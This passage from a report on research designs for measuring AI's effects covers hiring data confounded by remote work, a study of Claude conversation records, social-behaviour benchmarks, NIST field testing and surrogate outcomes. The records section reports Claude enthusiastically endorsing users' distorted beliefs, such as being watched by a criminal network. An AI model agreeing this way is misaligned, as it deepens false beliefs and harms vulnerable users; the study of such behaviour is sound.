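Counting workers by occupation also misses graduates who can't find work in their field, such as one who looks for a programming job but ends up working in a café. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) instead measures exposure to AI by college major, which stays the same whatever job a graduate takes. It bases each major's exposure on the jobs its graduates typically took before AI spread.

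### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies of AI may therefore have measured an effect of remote work. A beginner who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job.

They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. They then estimated how the junior share of new hires changed from 2023 in occupations with one standard deviation more of each:

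| | Considered separately | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.34 percentage points | −0.41 |
| Suitability for remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |

A short calculation explains why the AI estimate shrinks so much. Suppose one standard deviation of AI exposure really changes the junior share by *a*, one standard deviation of remote work changes it by *w*, and the two have a correlation of *r*. A study that looks only at AI will then find

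apparent effect of AI = *a* + *rw*

With *a* = −0.41, *w* = −1.42 and *r* = 0.66, the formula gives the −1.34 in the table. Exchanging *a* and *w* gives the −1.69 for remote work. The correlation *r* is a little lower than 0.77 because it is calculated from the values used in the estimate rather than the ranks. On these numbers, about two thirds of the apparent effect of AI comes from remote work.

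This conclusion depends on how well each study measures the two kinds of exposure. If the ratings of AI exposure are much noisier than those of remote work, the estimated effect of remote work will include some of AI's effect. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain their result. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share after they accounted for remote work. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and classify jobs by seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and classify people by age. Either difference could affect the results.

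Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Jobs with only one of the two exposures.** Bank tellers and receptionists have fairly high exposure to AI but can't easily work from home. Family therapists can work from home but have relatively low exposure to AI. If AI is responsible, beginners should lose jobs at the bank counter, and if remote work is, they should lose them in therapy practices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth for young people in the more exposed jobs whether or not the jobs suited remote work. However, few occupations have one exposure without the other. Only two that suit remote work are in the least exposed fifth.
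- **Timing.** In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release of ChatGPT, which suggests another cause. On the other hand, the gap kept growing until June 2026, when the sudden move to remote work was six years old. Remote work could still explain this if firms took years to change how they hire.
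- **What firms actually did.** Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms that hadn't. Junior hiring and advertisements for people with little experience later fell by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms with remote jobs. They had no equivalent data on which firms adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't identify the firms in their data, but they found the sharpest decline in the states where people use Claude most.
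- **Reversals.** Some firms have called their staff back to the office while using more AI than before. If these firms start hiring beginners again, remote work becomes the more likely explanation.

Overall unemployment is less informative. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* observes that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees as well as among graduates. It concludes that AI is probably not the cause, because those without degrees are much less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs. But a weak economy could have raised unemployment in both groups while AI raised it further among graduates.

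The most convincing evidence would come from companies that introduce AI in a random order. If a company plans to give all 200 of its offices an AI assistant over two years, it could draw lots to decide which offices go first, then compare hiring in offices that have the assistant with hiring in those that don't yet. Remote work would then be equally common in both groups on average. The payroll data are good evidence that young people in exposed jobs have done worse, but without such an experiment they are weak evidence about how much of the difference is due to AI.

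### Reading records of use

Developers have records of people's conversations with AI systems, and with millions of them they can measure how often even very rare events occur. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or take actions that don't fit their own values.

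One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe and wrote summaries, which the researchers grouped by topic. No one had to read the users' private messages. About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Usually, a user proposed a belief, such as being under surveillance by a criminal network, and Claude enthusiastically agreed.

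The rate of moderate or severe risk also varied by topic, from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle to less than 1% in software development. An overall average would hide this, because software accounts for about 40% of use.

Rare events are hard to count accurately, however many conversations there are. If the AI rater wrongly flagged just one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of the conversations it flagged would be mistakes. When the researchers compared the AI's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe".

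A more basic difficulty is that a record shows what people said but not what happened to them afterwards. The researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action they regretted in 0.018%. Some users, for example, complained later that a message Claude had written for them didn't sound like them and had damaged a relationship. Most people who regret a message probably don't tell the chatbot, so the researchers consider these rates a lower bound.

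But the rates could also overstate Claude's influence. A person who ends a relationship after talking to Claude might have ended it anyway, perhaps with a worse message. Someone who believes in a conspiracy may have believed in it before the conversation. The study doesn't compare what these people did with what they would have done without Claude, so it measures how often such conversations occur, not how much harm they cause. For privacy reasons, it examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect a person gradually becoming more dependent over months.

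Researchers could learn more about consequences from records if users agreed to let them link the records to later surveys. They could also combine the records with an experiment, giving a random group of users a version of the model that agrees with them less and asking both groups some months later about their beliefs and relationships. They would have to ask about more than satisfaction, because in feedback that users sent to Anthropic, conversations with moderate or severe risk received more positive ratings than average.

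### Testing how a system treats people

Benchmarks of social behaviour are meant to warn developers about a model's harmful effects before millions of people use it. They test whether the model does things that experts consider good or bad for people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, introduced in the previous section, does this with simulated users. For instance, when a simulated pupil asks for help, guiding the pupil towards a solution counts as good, and simply doing the task counts as bad.

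The designers drew the behaviours from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks and wrote scenarios for both teenagers and adults. Another AI model plays the user, and a third judges the conversation. The ten models they tested showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant cases, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Each model had only six conversations for each behaviour, which is enough for an average over hundreds of behaviours but not for a firm conclusion about any one of them.

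Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, this is two thirds of the possible improvement over chance ((83.3 − 50)/(100 − 50)), which matches the published figure of 0.667. The designers also checked whether the simulated users were realistic and whether the judge gave the same verdict twice.

These checks support the claim that the benchmark measures the behaviours it describes, but its assumptions about whether those behaviours help or harm people rest on earlier research and expert opinion. Some of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, a chatbot that refuses to do a tired pupil's homework may teach the pupil to think, or the pupil may switch to a different chatbot. The benchmark's designers say that such tests should eventually connect the behaviours to measured outcomes in people.

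To test the benchmark's predictive validity, researchers could randomly assign people to the ten models for several months and see whether those given higher-scoring models end up better off. With only ten models, the correlation between the models' scores and their users' outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Researchers would learn more by creating versions of one model that differ in a single behaviour, such as how readily they do users' homework.

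Public bodies can also test products with real users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in 2024. ARIA combines ordinary model tests with red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, and field testing, in which people use it as they would in everyday life. The pilot's tasks included discussing television series without spoiling the plot and planning meals for people with dietary requirements.

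Field tests can reveal problems that simulated users wouldn't, such as a warning that the model gives but nobody reads. A public body also has less reason than a developer to make the product look good. But using a meal planner for an hour doesn't show what someone will eat over the next year, and volunteers may be more careful when they know someone is watching. To measure lasting effects, NIST would have to contact the participants again later and compare them with people who hadn't used the system.

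### Forecasting late outcomes from early ones

When an outcome will take ten years to appear but people must decide sooner, researchers look for a surrogate, an early measure they can use in place of the late one. Medical trials often use blood pressure instead of strokes, for example.

It isn't enough for the early and late outcomes to be correlated. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion in 1989. Let *S* be the early measure and *Y* the late outcome. Besides predicting *Y*, a good surrogate has to satisfy

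P(*Y* | *S*, treatment) = P(*Y* | *S*)

If the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measure, then once we know someone's early result, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't change our forecast of their late outcome. If the treatment also works in some other way, the forecast may be badly wrong.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a tragic example. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The trial's researchers first checked that a drug worked on a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to continue with it or take a placebo. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the results after an average of ten months were as follows:

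| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs improved the early measure by suppressing the harmless-looking extra beats, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, and they more than doubled the death rate. A study that measured only the extra beats would not have revealed this, however large it was.

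One way to reduce the danger is to use several early measures, so that there are fewer ways for an effect to bypass them all. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed this idea into the surrogate index. It has three steps:

1. In older data that include both early and late outcomes, estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early results. Call this forecast *h*(*S*).
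2. Run a new trial and calculate *h*(*S*) for every participant from their early results.
3. Subtract the average forecast without the treatment from the average forecast with it. The difference estimates the long-run effect.

The economists tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-run results were already known. The index used employment data from only the first six quarters, and its estimate was close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years.

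The method requires a fair trial and two assumptions. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, and the relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the trial as in the older data. AI can easily break the second assumption. Suppose that in data from before chatbots, each extra point in homework marks is associated with an extra half point in the final exam. If an AI assistant raises homework marks by ten points, the index predicts a gain of five points in the exam. But if the marks rose because the assistant did the homework, exam results may fall.

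A surrogate for learning should therefore include something the assistant can't do for the pupil, such as a short test without AI. Researchers could also look for early signs of harm, such as less practice or less willingness to start a task alone. They could check the index each year as the first pupils reach their exams, although by then the newest pupils would be using a different assistant. CAST corrected the doctors' mistake because its researchers kept counting deaths, so a surrogate is safest as a provisional answer while the slower study continues.

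### Choosing a design

Researchers can use a cheap study to decide where an expensive one is worthwhile. To find out whether AI harms pupils' writing, for example, they could first check usage records for how many pupils have AI write whole essays. A trial could then test whether doing so lowers pupils' unaided scores within a few months, and a comparison of school districts could later show whether exam results fell where more pupils used AI. If all three results were consistent with harm, a single flaw would be unlikely to explain them, because each study would have a different weakness.

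The ratings below are rough and assume that researchers carry out each design well.

| Design | Cost | Delay | Causal strength | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal randomised trial | High | Weeks to years | High for whatever the researchers randomise | Participants only; misses most spillovers |
| Trial that varies the share of users | Very high | Months to years | High, including for spillovers within a place | Whole schools, towns or markets, if they are separate enough |
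| Comparison of more and less exposed groups | Low if the data exist | Months to years after AI spreads | Moderate to low; other changes may affect the same groups | Millions of people, but only recorded outcomes |
| Usage records | Low for the developer | Days | Low without an experiment | Millions of conversations, but not what happens afterwards |
| Benchmark of behaviour towards people | Low to moderate | Days | High for the model's behaviour, none for effects on people | Many behaviours, with simulated users |
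| Field test with real users | Moderate to high | Weeks to months | Low without a comparison group | Real use, usually by few people for a short time |
| Forecast from early outcomes | Low once a trial and older data exist | Months instead of years | Depends on assumptions that only later data can fully test | Late outcomes, if the old relations still hold |
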